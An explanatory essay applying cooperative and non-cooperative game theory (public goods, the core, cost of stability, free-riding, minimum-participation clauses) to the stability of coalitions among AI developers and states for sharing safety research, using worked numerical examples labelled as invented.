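# Stability of coalitions for shared AI safety research among developers and states

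## What is shared, between whom, and what counts as lasting

A coalition for shared AI safety research is a group of AI developers, states or both whose members contribute to work on making AI systems less likely to cause harm and let one another use the results. Many members are competitors. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with two of its main rivals, Anthropic and Google, on a common standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). All three are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the current limit of capability. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cited a press report that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

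Whether rivals maintain a coalition for shared AI safety research depends a good deal on what they contribute and who else can use it.

### What members can pool

Some contributions are much easier than others to keep from outsiders.

- Test methods are easy to copy once somebody publishes them, and a developer that wants outsiders to believe its results has to publish something about how it got them. The results themselves are easier to keep back. So are the exact test questions, and there secrecy has a use: a developer can train a model on questions it has seen, and the score then means little.
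- Alignment techniques, the methods for getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, leak slowly. A company can hold one as a trade secret for a while. But AI researchers have a habit of posting papers and code openly, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expect such knowledge to reach the rest of the field in the end.
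- Incident and threat reports start as secrets, since at first only the developer knows what went wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" on accidents, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. A report that describes a method of attack may have to stay within a trusted circle, because attackers can read too.
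- Model access is very easy to withhold. OpenAI signed agreements in 2026 that let four named evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) into its internal systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Depending on the evaluation they may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. Nobody else gets in on the strength of those agreements, though anyone can read what the evaluators publish.
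- Money goes only where the payer sends it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal gave rise to the planned standards body, wrote that its funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, The Straits Times reported.
- Computing power is as easy to withhold as money, and an hour of chip time that one team uses is an hour another team does not have.

Governments can pool much the same things, and some already run a network of state AI institutes. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers jointly strengthen safety research institutions, share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring incidents.

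Economists call a good rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A public good is neither. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate as an example. A club good, such as a satellite network or an academic journal, is excludable but not rival, so members can share it with little loss and still withhold it from outsiders. Money and computing power are private goods, which are both rival and excludable.

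A safety coalition therefore turns private goods into public or club goods. Each member contributes resources it could have used for itself and receives benefits that others may share. Spillover is the part of one party's research that benefits others who did not fund it. A published test method has much more spillover than a result in a members-only database. Research can also change category. For example, a discovery might be a club good at first and a public good two years later, once everyone has worked out how it is done.

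### Two games that shared research can resemble

In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A party's payoff is what it ends up with after costs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no party could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each contribute to two projects (the numbers are invented). In the first, each can spend $6 million on its own alignment technique and publish it, and each published technique is worth $4 million to each developer. In the second, each can spend $6 million on adding its incident records to a common database. The database is worth $10 million to each developer if it has both sets of records and nothing if it has only one, because the patterns show up only when the sets are combined.

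| Who contributes | Techniques: payoff to A, B ($ million) | Database: payoff to A, B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Only A | −2, 4 | −6, 0 |
| Only B | 4, −2 | 0, −6 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For the techniques, if B publishes, A gets 4 by holding back and only 2 by publishing. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too and loses 2 by publishing alone. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, although they would get 2 each if both published. Both holding back is the only Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each confess although both would fare better if both kept quiet.

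With the database, by contrast, A does best to join if B joins (4 against 0) and to stay out if B stays out (0 against −6), so there are two equilibria, both in and both out. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Which equilibrium results depends on what each party expects the other to do. If A thinks B will join with probability p, A's expected payoff from joining is 10p − 6, so A should join if p is above 60%.

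Reassurance is enough to hold a coalition together for the database. In a single round it doesn't help with the techniques, because A loses 2 by publishing, whatever it believes B will do. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and one way is to turn the techniques from a public good into a club good. Suppose each developer can keep most of its technique from a free-rider, a party that enjoys others' contributions without making any, so that free-riding brings in 1 instead of 4. Sharing is then A's best reply to B's sharing (2 against 1), and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

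Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described an early version of the problem for AI in a 2019 paper, which OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarises. Each company may prefer to finish its safety work before a release but cut it short for fear that a competitor will reach the market first. This is a collective action problem because every party would be better off if all acted with care, but each has a reason not to. The summary defines cooperation as taking proper precautions while continuing to compete, and presents joint research as one of four ways to encourage it.

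The summary lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, which map fairly well onto the table. One is trust, which is p. The other four concern payoffs: a larger gain when all cooperate, less harm to a company whose rival does not cooperate, a smaller gain from not cooperating, and a larger shared loss when precautions fail. A maker of USB connectors, for instance, gains little by departing from the standard because its plugs would not fit. The argument rests on analogies like this one and on hypothetical companies, and it does not estimate any real developer's payoffs. It makes a good case that the problem exists, but it cannot show which game AI developers are playing.

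Developers and states are probably playing several games. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that depend on everyone's combined efforts, goods that depend on the weakest participant, and goods that one breakthrough can supply. When safety depends on the weakest participant, the game looks like a stag hunt, since care at nine developers may be worth little if the tenth releases a dangerous system. A breakthrough needs only one party willing to do the work. If a technique is worth 7 rather than 4 to its maker, each of two developers gains 1 by doing the work whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might sometimes be in this position, though they add that uncoordinated action could also feed a race. They also see a prisoner's dilemma between states, each reluctant to spend on safety if it fears that a competitor will spend on offensive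 capabilities instead.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

A larger question is whether AI safety as a whole is a global public good. The case for this is that harm from an advanced system could cross any border. When a developer prevents such harm, nobody can exclude any country from the benefit, and protecting one country doesn't reduce the protection of others. Treating safety as a public good also explains why markets supply too little of it, since the developer bears the cost but captures only part of the benefit, and gives governments a reason to pay for more.

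Blomquist and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. Much safety research overlaps with capability research, the work meant to make AI systems able to do more. Test protocols, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from it, but alignment research and methods for overseeing very capable models often are not, so states may guard them as strategic assets. The label could also blur responsibility, because a few developers and states create most of the risk, and calling safety everybody's concern may make them less accountable. Companies might invest less if they expect to have to give away what they paid for. Poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their access to the technology, much as they feared that emissions limits would slow their industrialisation.

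People also use the label to mean different things. In the 2024 statements that Blomquist and colleagues surveyed, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice applied it to safety protocols and verification methods, while the Manhattan Declaration applied it to scientific understanding of AI. A United Nations advisory body also included institutional capacity and development infrastructure.

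Distinguishing the outcome from the means, as Blomquist and colleagues do at several points, resolves much of the disagreement. A low risk of an AI catastrophe is clearly a public good, but only some of the tools for achieving it are, and many can be withheld from outsiders for at least some time. Outsiders can therefore enjoy the lower risk without contributing, which makes a coalition harder to sustain, but they may still want to join for the techniques, results and access that members hold. The strength of that incentive is an empirical question, and the paper, which is conceptual and ends with a research agenda, gives no figures on it.

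### Research, standards and slowing down

People often conflate three arrangements when they talk about AI companies "working together on safety". Developers can share research. They can adopt common standards, where each promises to meet the same minimum without having to show the others anything. Or they can agree to slow the growth of capabilities. Only sharing research makes a group a research coalition. The other two arrangements matter to the coalition when they change a member's reasons to stay.

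The White House's AI accord includes standards and auditing commitments that each company could meet without sharing any research results with the others. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

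The best-known proposal for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He also combined the arrangements. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one step in which companies in democratic countries would coordinate on both common safety standards and limits to capability growth, with limited exemptions from antitrust law.

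Developers have less reason to cheat on an agreement to share test results than on an agreement to slow down. Withholding a test result saves a developer some staff time and perhaps some embarrassment, while breaking a slowdown alone may give it a lead over the whole industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The same members could plausibly share tests for years without ever agreeing on the pace of development.

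Still, one arrangement can strengthen or weaken another. A standard that requires a particular test makes shared work on that test more valuable. It also gives companies a reason to join that is unrelated to research, namely a say in the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel", and CNA quotes him describing the dispute as one over "who writes them, who gets to participate". A slowdown would give joint research more time, but if one agreement covers both, a company that leaves to race also withdraws its research contributions.

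### Three senses of "lasting"

A coalition can last in the sense that the organisation survives, that its members keep contributing, or that the work continues to reduce risk. Survival is the easiest to achieve.

For example, suppose the two developers described earlier join a body that charges each member $1 million a year, and that being listed as a member is worth $2 million to a company's reputation. A member that does no research comes out $1 million ahead. Doing the research still costs $6 million and returns $4 million, so it would leave the member $2 million worse off than doing none. Both developers therefore stay, pay their fees and publish nothing. The body is stable in the sense that neither gains by leaving, but it produces no research unless it makes the listing conditional on contributions and can check them. A count of members would reveal withdrawal, meaning open departure,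 but not defection, where a member breaks the agreement while formally staying in.

Steady contributions do not guarantee lower risk either. Members may share only what they would have published anyway, or the danger may come from a developer outside the group. Some of the shared work may be labelled as safety but mainly advance capabilities, which Blomquist and colleagues discuss as "safety-washing". 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports a related doubt from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body. This person thought that new organisations of this kind may not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry. This is one unnamed person's opinion, not evidence that any particular body has failed, but the arithmetic above shows how such an organisation could fail to solve the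 problem without anyone acting in bad faith.

Lower risk is also the hardest of the three to measure. An auditor can count members and add up money, staff hours and published tests. Nobody can observe an accident that a shared test prevented, and a year without accidents may be due more to luck than to research. A coalition can also lower risk without lasting as an organisation, for example by completing a good test that developers adopt before the coalition dissolves.

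## What a group gains together and when no subgroup wants to leave

In a coalition of three or more developers, some members can leave together and continue without the rest, whereas a coalition of two ends when either leaves. A division of the gains among three or more therefore has to satisfy every possible subgroup as well as each member. Cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can sign binding agreements, provides a way to check whether such a division exists.

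Checking whether any subgroup would want to leave starts with a list of what each group could achieve by itself. For a set of parties N, the characteristic function v(S) gives the total worth, after costs, that the members of a group S can obtain by working together. An empty group is worth nothing, and v(N) is the worth of the grand coalition, which includes everyone. The theory assumes that members can pass worth to one another through transfers (payments in money or in kind).

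Suppose three labs are considering pooling their work on safety tests. Lab A has good test methods, Lab B has a large archive of incidents, and Lab C has capable staff with little to work on. The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Worth ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| A alone | 4 |
| B alone | 2 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 7 |
| B and C | 4 |
| All three | 14 |

This game is superadditive, which means that two groups with no member in common never lose by merging:

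v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

A and B make 10 together and 6 apart, for example, and bringing in C raises the 10 to 14.

The game also has a stronger property, convexity. For any two groups, including groups that share members,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

where S ∩ T is the set of members that belong to both. In practice this means that a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as it would to a smaller group inside it. C adds 3 to A, 2 to B, and 4 to A and B together. The same pattern holds for the other two labs, so everybody's reason to join grows as the group grows.

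### A division that holds

The core is the set of divisions that leave no subgroup better off on its own. If x(i) is what member i receives, a division is in the core when

Σ x(i) over all members = v(N), and Σ x(i) over the members of S ≥ v(S) for every group S.

An equal split gives each lab 4.67. No lab would leave by itself, since even A makes only 4 alone. But A and B receive 9.33 between them and could make 10 without C, so the equal split is not in the core. Moving 0.67 from C to the other two gives 5, 5 and 4, which is in the core, as is 7, 5 and 2.

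C can get at most 4 in the core, because A and B together need at least 10 of the 14. A can get from 4 to 10 and B from 2 to 7, as long as each pair also gets enough to stay, so many divisions are in the core. The Shapley value, which gives each member the average of what it adds, is a single division, and in a convex game it is always in the core.

### When no division holds

Now suppose that sharing among all three creates problems that sharing between two does not. More people have access, so more results leak, and three legal departments need months to agree. The worth of the coalition of all three falls from 14 to 10, while every other figure stays the same.

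The game is still superadditive, though only just, because A and B together plus C alone also come to 10. The pairs must still get at least 10, 7 and 4, which is 21 in total. That total counts each lab twice, so the three labs would need 10.5 to satisfy every pair. They have only 10, so the core is empty.

Bargaining can then cycle, even though each new deal benefits both labs that make it. Suppose A and B leave and take 6 and 4. C, which now has nothing, offers A 6.5 of the 7 that A and C can make together and keeps 0.5. B is down to the 2 it makes alone, so it offers C 0.8 and takes 3.2. A, now alone with 4, offers B the original split of 6 and 4, and both gain by accepting.

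Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general condition in the 1960s. Give each group S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, so that for every member the weights of the groups it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such set of weights,

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

Each weight can be read as the fraction of a year that a group works together. Each lab divides its year among several groups, and each group produces its worth in proportion to the time it works. If some part-time timetable produces more than everyone working together full time, no division of the full group's output can satisfy all the groups. Here the timetable that matters has each lab spend half the year with each of its two partners. It produces (10 + 7 + 4) / 2 = 10.5, which is less than 14 and more than 10.

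An outsider who wants the coalition to survive could make up the difference. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment, made only if nobody leaves, that makes the core non-empty. For the three labs it is 0.5, and the only stable division then gives 6.5 to A, 3.5 to B and 0.5 to C. A government could pay this, or the labs could close the gap themselves by cutting 0.5 from their leaks and coordination costs, which may well be easier than finding a donor.

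The subsidy can also be large. Suppose any four of six equally able labs can complete a test suite worth 1, but no three can. To keep every group of four from leaving, the labs need a quarter each, or 1.5 in total, so the subsidy is half the worth of the project. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n members, the cost of stability is at most (√n − 1) times v(N). With nine members, this limit is twice what the coalition produces. The limit is close to the best possible when n is large.

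A donor would also need to know the figures in the table, and each lab has a reason to exaggerate what it could do without the others.

### What outsiders do

A single number v(S) can describe a group's worth only if that worth does not depend on what outsiders do. In safety research it usually does, because a lab outside the group can release a dangerous system that harms the members, and it can use whatever the members publish.

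A group's worth can depend on whether outsiders work together or separately. Economists represent this with a partition function, V(S, π), where S is the group and π describes how all the parties have sorted themselves into groups. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) distinguishes positive externalities, where a group gains when outsiders merge, from negative ones, where it loses. Published safety research is a positive externality, but a third lab may suffer a negative one if two rivals merge their efforts and stop publishing.

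Two more facts complicate the version in which all three labs make 14. If C leaves while A and B keep working together and publishing, C can use their results and is worth 5 instead of 0. By releasing a badly tested system, C could also reduce what A and B make by 3, though it would hurt itself too. Whether the core is empty now depends on how a group that leaves expects the remaining labs to act.

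| Version of the core | Expected reaction of the others | C alone | A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | They do as much harm as they can | 0 | 7 | Not empty, and an equal split holds |
| Gamma | They break up and each acts alone | 0 | 10 | Not empty, but an equal split fails |
| Delta | They stay together | 5 | 10 | Empty, since 5 + 10 is more than 14 |

The alpha-core is the most permissive. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, points out that the alpha-core allows threats to discourage a group from leaving. In the example, the equal split is stable only because A and B fear that C would wreck something even though this would also hurt C, which is a poor basis for a safety coalition.

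The gamma-core assumes no such sabotage. When a group leaves, the remaining players split up and each does what is best for itself. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, studied countries whose pollution crosses borders and proved that the core is non-empty under this plausible assumption. Their proof also gives an explicit plan for cutting pollution that no group of countries can improve on by leaving. If safety research were enough like pollution control, an agreement among all developers and states could in principle hold, however strong the temptation to free-ride.

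The result does not hold in every game. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players acting alone get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can get 8 each by working together, but the third then falls to 5 because it had been benefiting from what they did separately. The third player will not accept less than 15, and the other two want 16 between them, which makes 31 in total. Full cooperation produces at most 29, so the core is empty even though all three players can do better than they do alone. Something similar could happen if two labs started a closed joint project in place of open research that a third lab relied on.

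### Would the rest really break up?

The usual objection to the gamma-core is that its threat may not be credible. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, explain that the agreement holds because any departure would make all of it fall apart. But if C leaves, A and B make 10 by staying together and only 6 by splitting up. C therefore has good reason to doubt that they would split, and under the delta assumption it leaves.

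One way to deal with doubtful threats is to count only those that the remaining players could carry out without giving up what they have already won. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) proposes a "strong core" along these lines for a different class of games. A and B's threat to split would fail that test, at least if we consider only the immediate payoff.

Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, replied that farsighted players care about where they end up. He argued that if groups can freely merge and break apart, those left behind after a departure do best to split into single players, and the grand coalition is stable. In the three-lab example, suppose A and B split for a year and give up 4, and C, with nothing to free-ride on, comes back and accepts 2. A and B then get 12 a year instead of 10 and recover their loss in two years. This works only if C comes back and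 A and B can tolerate a year without joint safety work.

Grabisch and colleagues mention that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, and the other members did not dissolve either treaty. Two cases are not conclusive, but they are evidence against assuming that one exit normally causes an agreement to collapse completely.

Expectations about how the others will react to a departure also matter a lot in other fields. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) models a cartel of all firms, which can be stable with any number of members if they expect it to dissolve when one leaves. If they expect no reaction, it can be stable only with few firms, fairly low demand or large differences in costs. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, described a similar split among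 economists who study pollution treaties. Some expected only small groups to sign because members would have reasons to leave one by one, while others thought an agreement including everyone could last.

C probably can't be sure whether A and B would stay together if it left. If it puts the probability that they would at q, it expects 5q from leaving. A and B need 10 of the 14, so they can offer C at most 4, and the coalition can hold as long as q is no more than 80%.

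Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove a more general result for games in which all players are alike. With three players and positive externalities, an equal split is stable if each player thinks the other two would be unlikely enough to stay together if it left. For larger games, they assume that as the number of players rises, groups give less weight to favourable outcomes, in which outsiders form large coalitions. They justify this by arguing that many outsiders are hard to coordinate. But the players' beliefs need not be correct, so a coalition could hold for years because everyone wrongly expects it to collapse if one member leaves. If a member then left and the coalition survived, several others could leave too.

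### A favourable case: sharing the cost of security

Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan's *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) identifies a setting in which a stable division always exists. It models firms whose weaknesses spread to their partners, as when malware passes from one company's systems to another's. Each firm can pay to remove its own weakness, pay to guard its links with partners it considers unsafe, or accept an expected penalty.

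An invented example shows why this game is convex. Two labs use the same contractor, whose poor security exposes both. Each lab can protect itself at a cost of 5. Fixing the contractor's security costs 6 but would save the contractor only 2 in penalties, so someone else has to cover the remaining 4.

Suppose first that a lab can see only what happens inside its own group and assumes the worst about everyone else. A lab that leaves must then spend 5 on guarding, even if the contractor is safe, so it does better to stay and pay 2, half of the uncovered cost. Two labs without the contractor save nothing by forming a group, since each must still guard itself. But a second lab that joins a group already containing the first lab and the contractor saves 5, because the repair protects it too. The gain from joining rises with the size of the group, a property called convexity. Gopalakrishnan and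 Sankaranarayanan prove that this holds for any network and any costs in their model, as long as information is private and firms assume the worst about outsiders.

If everyone can see whether the contractor is safe, a lab that leaves can pay nothing and expect the other lab to pay the full 4, since that is still cheaper than spending 5 on guarding. Both labs can reason this way, and the contractor won't pay the 4 either, so no division is stable. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan show that public information can make the grand coalition unstable in this way, by letting firms free-ride and by removing one benefit of membership, learning what the others have done. Even partial publicity can be enough to make a coalition unstable, and a coalition that is unstable at one level of public information stays unstable when more becomes public.

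The result comes from work that did not study AI developers, so applying it to them takes some guesswork. The private-information condition looks most plausible for internal security. A developer usually cannot tell whether a rival has left its systems open to attack, and a cautious security team might well assume that it has. The condition could also hold for confidential incident records. It looks much less plausible for published test methods and evaluation results, because a developer can read those without joining a coalition.

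Some risks from a rival's AI system may also be impossible to guard against at any price. In the model, this strengthens the coalition because no smaller group can make itself safe. But this result depends on each developer assuming that every lab outside the group is dangerous. If the outside labs are visibly careful, a lab thinking of leaving may see its own departure as harmless.

So the favourable result probably applies better to a confidential pool of security information than to a public library of tests. But a coalition may need openness to convince the public that its members are doing the work, and that openness can give outsiders less reason to join.

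Even when a stable division exists, the members have to find it and arrange the payments. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan proposed a scheme that needs payments only between direct partners, and tested it with simulated costs on 50 real alliance networks from food manufacturing. The scheme existed in 56.7% of the simulations, but in only 2.6% and 4% for two networks where all six firms were partners of one another. A handful of frontier developers, each exposed to the mistakes of all the others, would be much like those two networks.

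## Free-riding and the size of a coalition that holds

A division in the core satisfies every subgroup, but the theory behind it assumes that members can make binding agreements. States answer to no higher authority, and a company can usually leave a joint body when it likes. For such parties, economists more often check the incentives of one party at a time. A coalition is stable by this test if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Stable coalitions tend to be small when they produce something that everyone can use.

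### A test for one party at a time

The test comes from the study of cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry of n identical firms, k of which form a cartel and set the price. The other firms take that price as given and sell as much as they want. The cartel keeps the price up by producing less, so an outsider gets the higher price without cutting its own output and always earns more than a member. They quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger would get from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

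It might seem to follow that every member would leave. But a firm that leaves also weakens the cartel, and then the price falls for everyone, including the firm that left. If M(k) is a member's profit in a cartel of k firms and F(k) is an outsider's profit, the two conditions are:

Internal stability: M(k) ≥ F(k − 1)

External stability: F(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

A member deciding whether to leave a cartel compares its current profit with what an outsider would earn if the cartel were one firm smaller. In one example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, three is the only stable cartel size in any industry with at least four firms. If there are ten firms and each would earn 100 without a cartel, then under the example's demand and cost curves each of the three members earns 102.3 and each of the seven outsiders earns 104.7. A member that left would earn 102.0, and an outsider that joined would earn 104.2,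 so no firm gains by switching.

They also proved that a finite number of identical firms always has some stable cartel. In the proof, firms join one at a time, starting from a single firm, for as long as joining is profitable. When the process stops, no outsider wants to join, and no member wants to leave because the last firm to join gained by it. The proof fails with infinitely many tiny firms. Stability depends on how much one exit changes the price, and here no single exit changes it, so any member can leave without losing the cartel price.

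### Ten identical developers

As an invented example, suppose ten identical developers can each do one unit of safety research or none, and everyone can use the results. Each unit lowers its maker's payoff by 1 and raises every developer's payoff, including the maker's, by 0.3. No developer would do the research alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.3. If all ten do it, each gains 3 and loses 1, for a payoff of 2.

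A unit of work by one member is worth 0.3k in total to a coalition of k members. If only one coalition can form and its members do whatever is best for them jointly, they do the work only when 0.3k is more than 1, which takes at least four members.

| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
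| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 2.7 |

At four, a member that left would bring the whole project down, because the remaining three would get only 0.9 from each unit. It therefore stays for 0.2. At five, a member can leave, watch the other four carry on and collect 1.2 instead of 0.5. An outsider facing a coalition of four has the same two numbers in front of it and stays out. Exactly four developers cooperate. (One or two could also "form a coalition" that does nothing, which is stable but of no interest.)

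Each of the four units is worth 3 to the ten developers combined and costs 1, so the net gain is 8, compared with 20 if all ten took part. Each of the six free-riders gains six times as much as each member. The arrangement is also fragile. If the members came to value a unit at 0.24 each rather than 0.3, the four would together get only 0.96 from a unit that costs 1, and they would stop contributing until a fifth joined.

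More valuable research attracts fewer members. At a benefit of 0.6, two developers are enough to make the work worthwhile, so a third member can leave without stopping it. The coalition shrinks to two and produces a gain of 10 out of a possible 50.

| Benefit of a unit to each developer | Members | Total gain | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
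| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

All ten join only when a unit of research is worth so little to each of them that producing it is justified only if all ten benefit. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. He concluded from two different models that when many countries share the resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what countries would do anyway. Large coalitions hold mainly where they achieve little. A long list of signatories on a research agreement is therefore weak evidence of success, since the agreement may ask for very little.

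### When parties can choose how much to do

The all-or-nothing choice in this example is crude, because a developer can do a little research or a lot. Suppose that party i does an amount q(i), that the total is Q, and that each party's payoff is

Q − q(i)²/2

The benefits are linear, so each extra unit is worth the same as the last. The costs are quadratic, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. An outsider does 1 unit, the point at which its marginal cost, q, equals its benefit of 1. A member of a coalition of k counts the benefit to all k members, so it does k units. The total is then k² units from the members plus n − k from the outsiders.

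If one member leaves, its own effort drops from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. The others have one member fewer to think about, so each of them cuts back by one unit. Total research falls by 2(k − 1), and the leaver loses that much in benefits. Staying is at least as good as leaving when

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

which rearranges to

(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

A member does at least as well by staying as by leaving only when the coalition has one to three members, so no larger coalition is stable. In a coalition of three, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving. A coalition of two is also stable because a third party gains nothing by joining. The limit is this low because a member's loss from leaving grows linearly with the coalition's size, while the saving grows with the square of that size.

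The size of a stable coalition does not depend on the number of parties, n. Its three members secure about 12% of what full cooperation would add to everyone's payoffs when there are ten parties, but about 0.1% when there are a hundred.

Other versions of the model give similar numbers. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Barrett's paper and a 1993 paper by Carraro and Siniscalco both found that typically only two or three countries join an environmental treaty without extra incentives. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis later put the maximum at four when benefits and costs are both quadratic. The number depends on the shape of the benefit and cost curves, but free-riding keeps it low in all these versions.

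### Are the assumptions too harsh?

These results assume identical parties, a single coalition, one exit at a time and leavers who look only one step ahead. Real developers and states differ greatly, and larger coalitions can hold when some members can pay others to take part. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, simulated twelve unequal spacefaring nations that could pay one another to clear up old satellites. The best stable coalition had six members and achieved 46% of what full cooperation would.

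Checking one party at a time also misses moves that several could make together. With a benefit of 0.3 and a coalition of four, each outsider gets 1.2 and each member gets 0.2. If four of the six outsiders joined at once, all eight members would get 1.4. The larger coalition would still fail the same test, because any one member could leave and get 2.1.

The same eight can do better in two separate coalitions of four. If any member left, its group's research would stop and its own payoff would fall from 1.4 to 1.2, so nobody leaves, and the total gain is 16 out of 20. Merging the two groups would remove this incentive to stay, since no single member of a coalition of eight is indispensable. Grabisch and colleagues list regional agreements among the ways economists have tried to enlarge cooperation. For safety research, the example suggests that one worldwide body isn't necessarily better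 than a few smaller ones, provided the groups don't repeat each other's work.

Short-sightedness is probably the most important of these assumptions. A developer that leaves a coalition of eight gets 2.1 as long as the other seven carry on. But a member of a coalition of seven gets 1.1 and could expect 1.2 as an outsider once membership had fallen to four, so others would follow until only four were left. The first leaver would then get 1.2 instead of the 1.4 it gave up, so it stays if it foresees this. A coalition of nine or ten still doesn't hold, because a leaver can expect the departures to stop at eight, which gives it 2.4. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, whose work Grabisch and colleagues summarise, developed this idea, known as farsighted stability, for environmental treaties. Farsighted stability lies between the delta and gamma assumptions about how the others will react.

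Farsightedness restores a larger coalition only if no outsider would take the leaver's place and the leaver cares about the fairly distant future. In the example, two developers are still outside the coalition of eight. If one of them would join to prevent the collapse, the leaver gets 2.4 and so gains by leaving. Suppose instead that nobody joins and the other seven carry on for a year before the coalition shrinks to four. The leaver gains 0.7 in that year and loses 0.2 in each later year, so leaving makes it worse off overall only after four and a half years. A company that expects its market position to change within months may not look that far ahead.

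### Nobody starts until enough have joined

A minimum-participation clause is meant to get the same result by contract. The agreement takes effect only once a stated number of parties have joined. If the ten developers set that number at ten, each chooses between a payoff of 2 with the agreement and 0 without it, so all ten join. If they set it at eight, eight join and two free-ride.

The clause works by making every member of a coalition of ten indispensable, which none would be otherwise. But it works only if the parties would enforce it. Suppose nine sign and the tenth refuses. The nine would get 1.7 each by going ahead, so they have a strong reason to waive the clause. If the tenth developer expects them to waive it, it stays out and gets 2.7. The threat to enforce the clause is more believable when waiving it requires a slow and public decision by many parties, or when the project can't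 work with a party missing.

A high threshold can also fail by accident. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of dropping out for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government, all ten join only about 60% of the time. A lower threshold reduces that risk but lets some parties free-ride. A clause that applies only at the start of an agreement doesn't deter members from leaving later. To do that, the agreement would have to lapse whenever membership fell below the minimum.

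### What people do in the laboratory

People often refuse to put up with free-riders even when they would come out slightly ahead, whereas the models assume that four members will tolerate six. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups decide whether to set up an institution that would punish those who failed to contribute to a public good. In theory, some players could gain by creating one that bound only themselves. The participants did create institutions, which raised both contributions and the group's overall payoff. But they didn't always succeed, and they were unwilling to go ahead when some players would be able to free-ride.

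Four developers who each got 0.2 while six outsiders each got 1.2 might well refuse to continue, so even the small coalition could fail. But a refusal to work for free-riders also makes a minimum-participation clause more believable, because signatories may really withdraw if others stay out.

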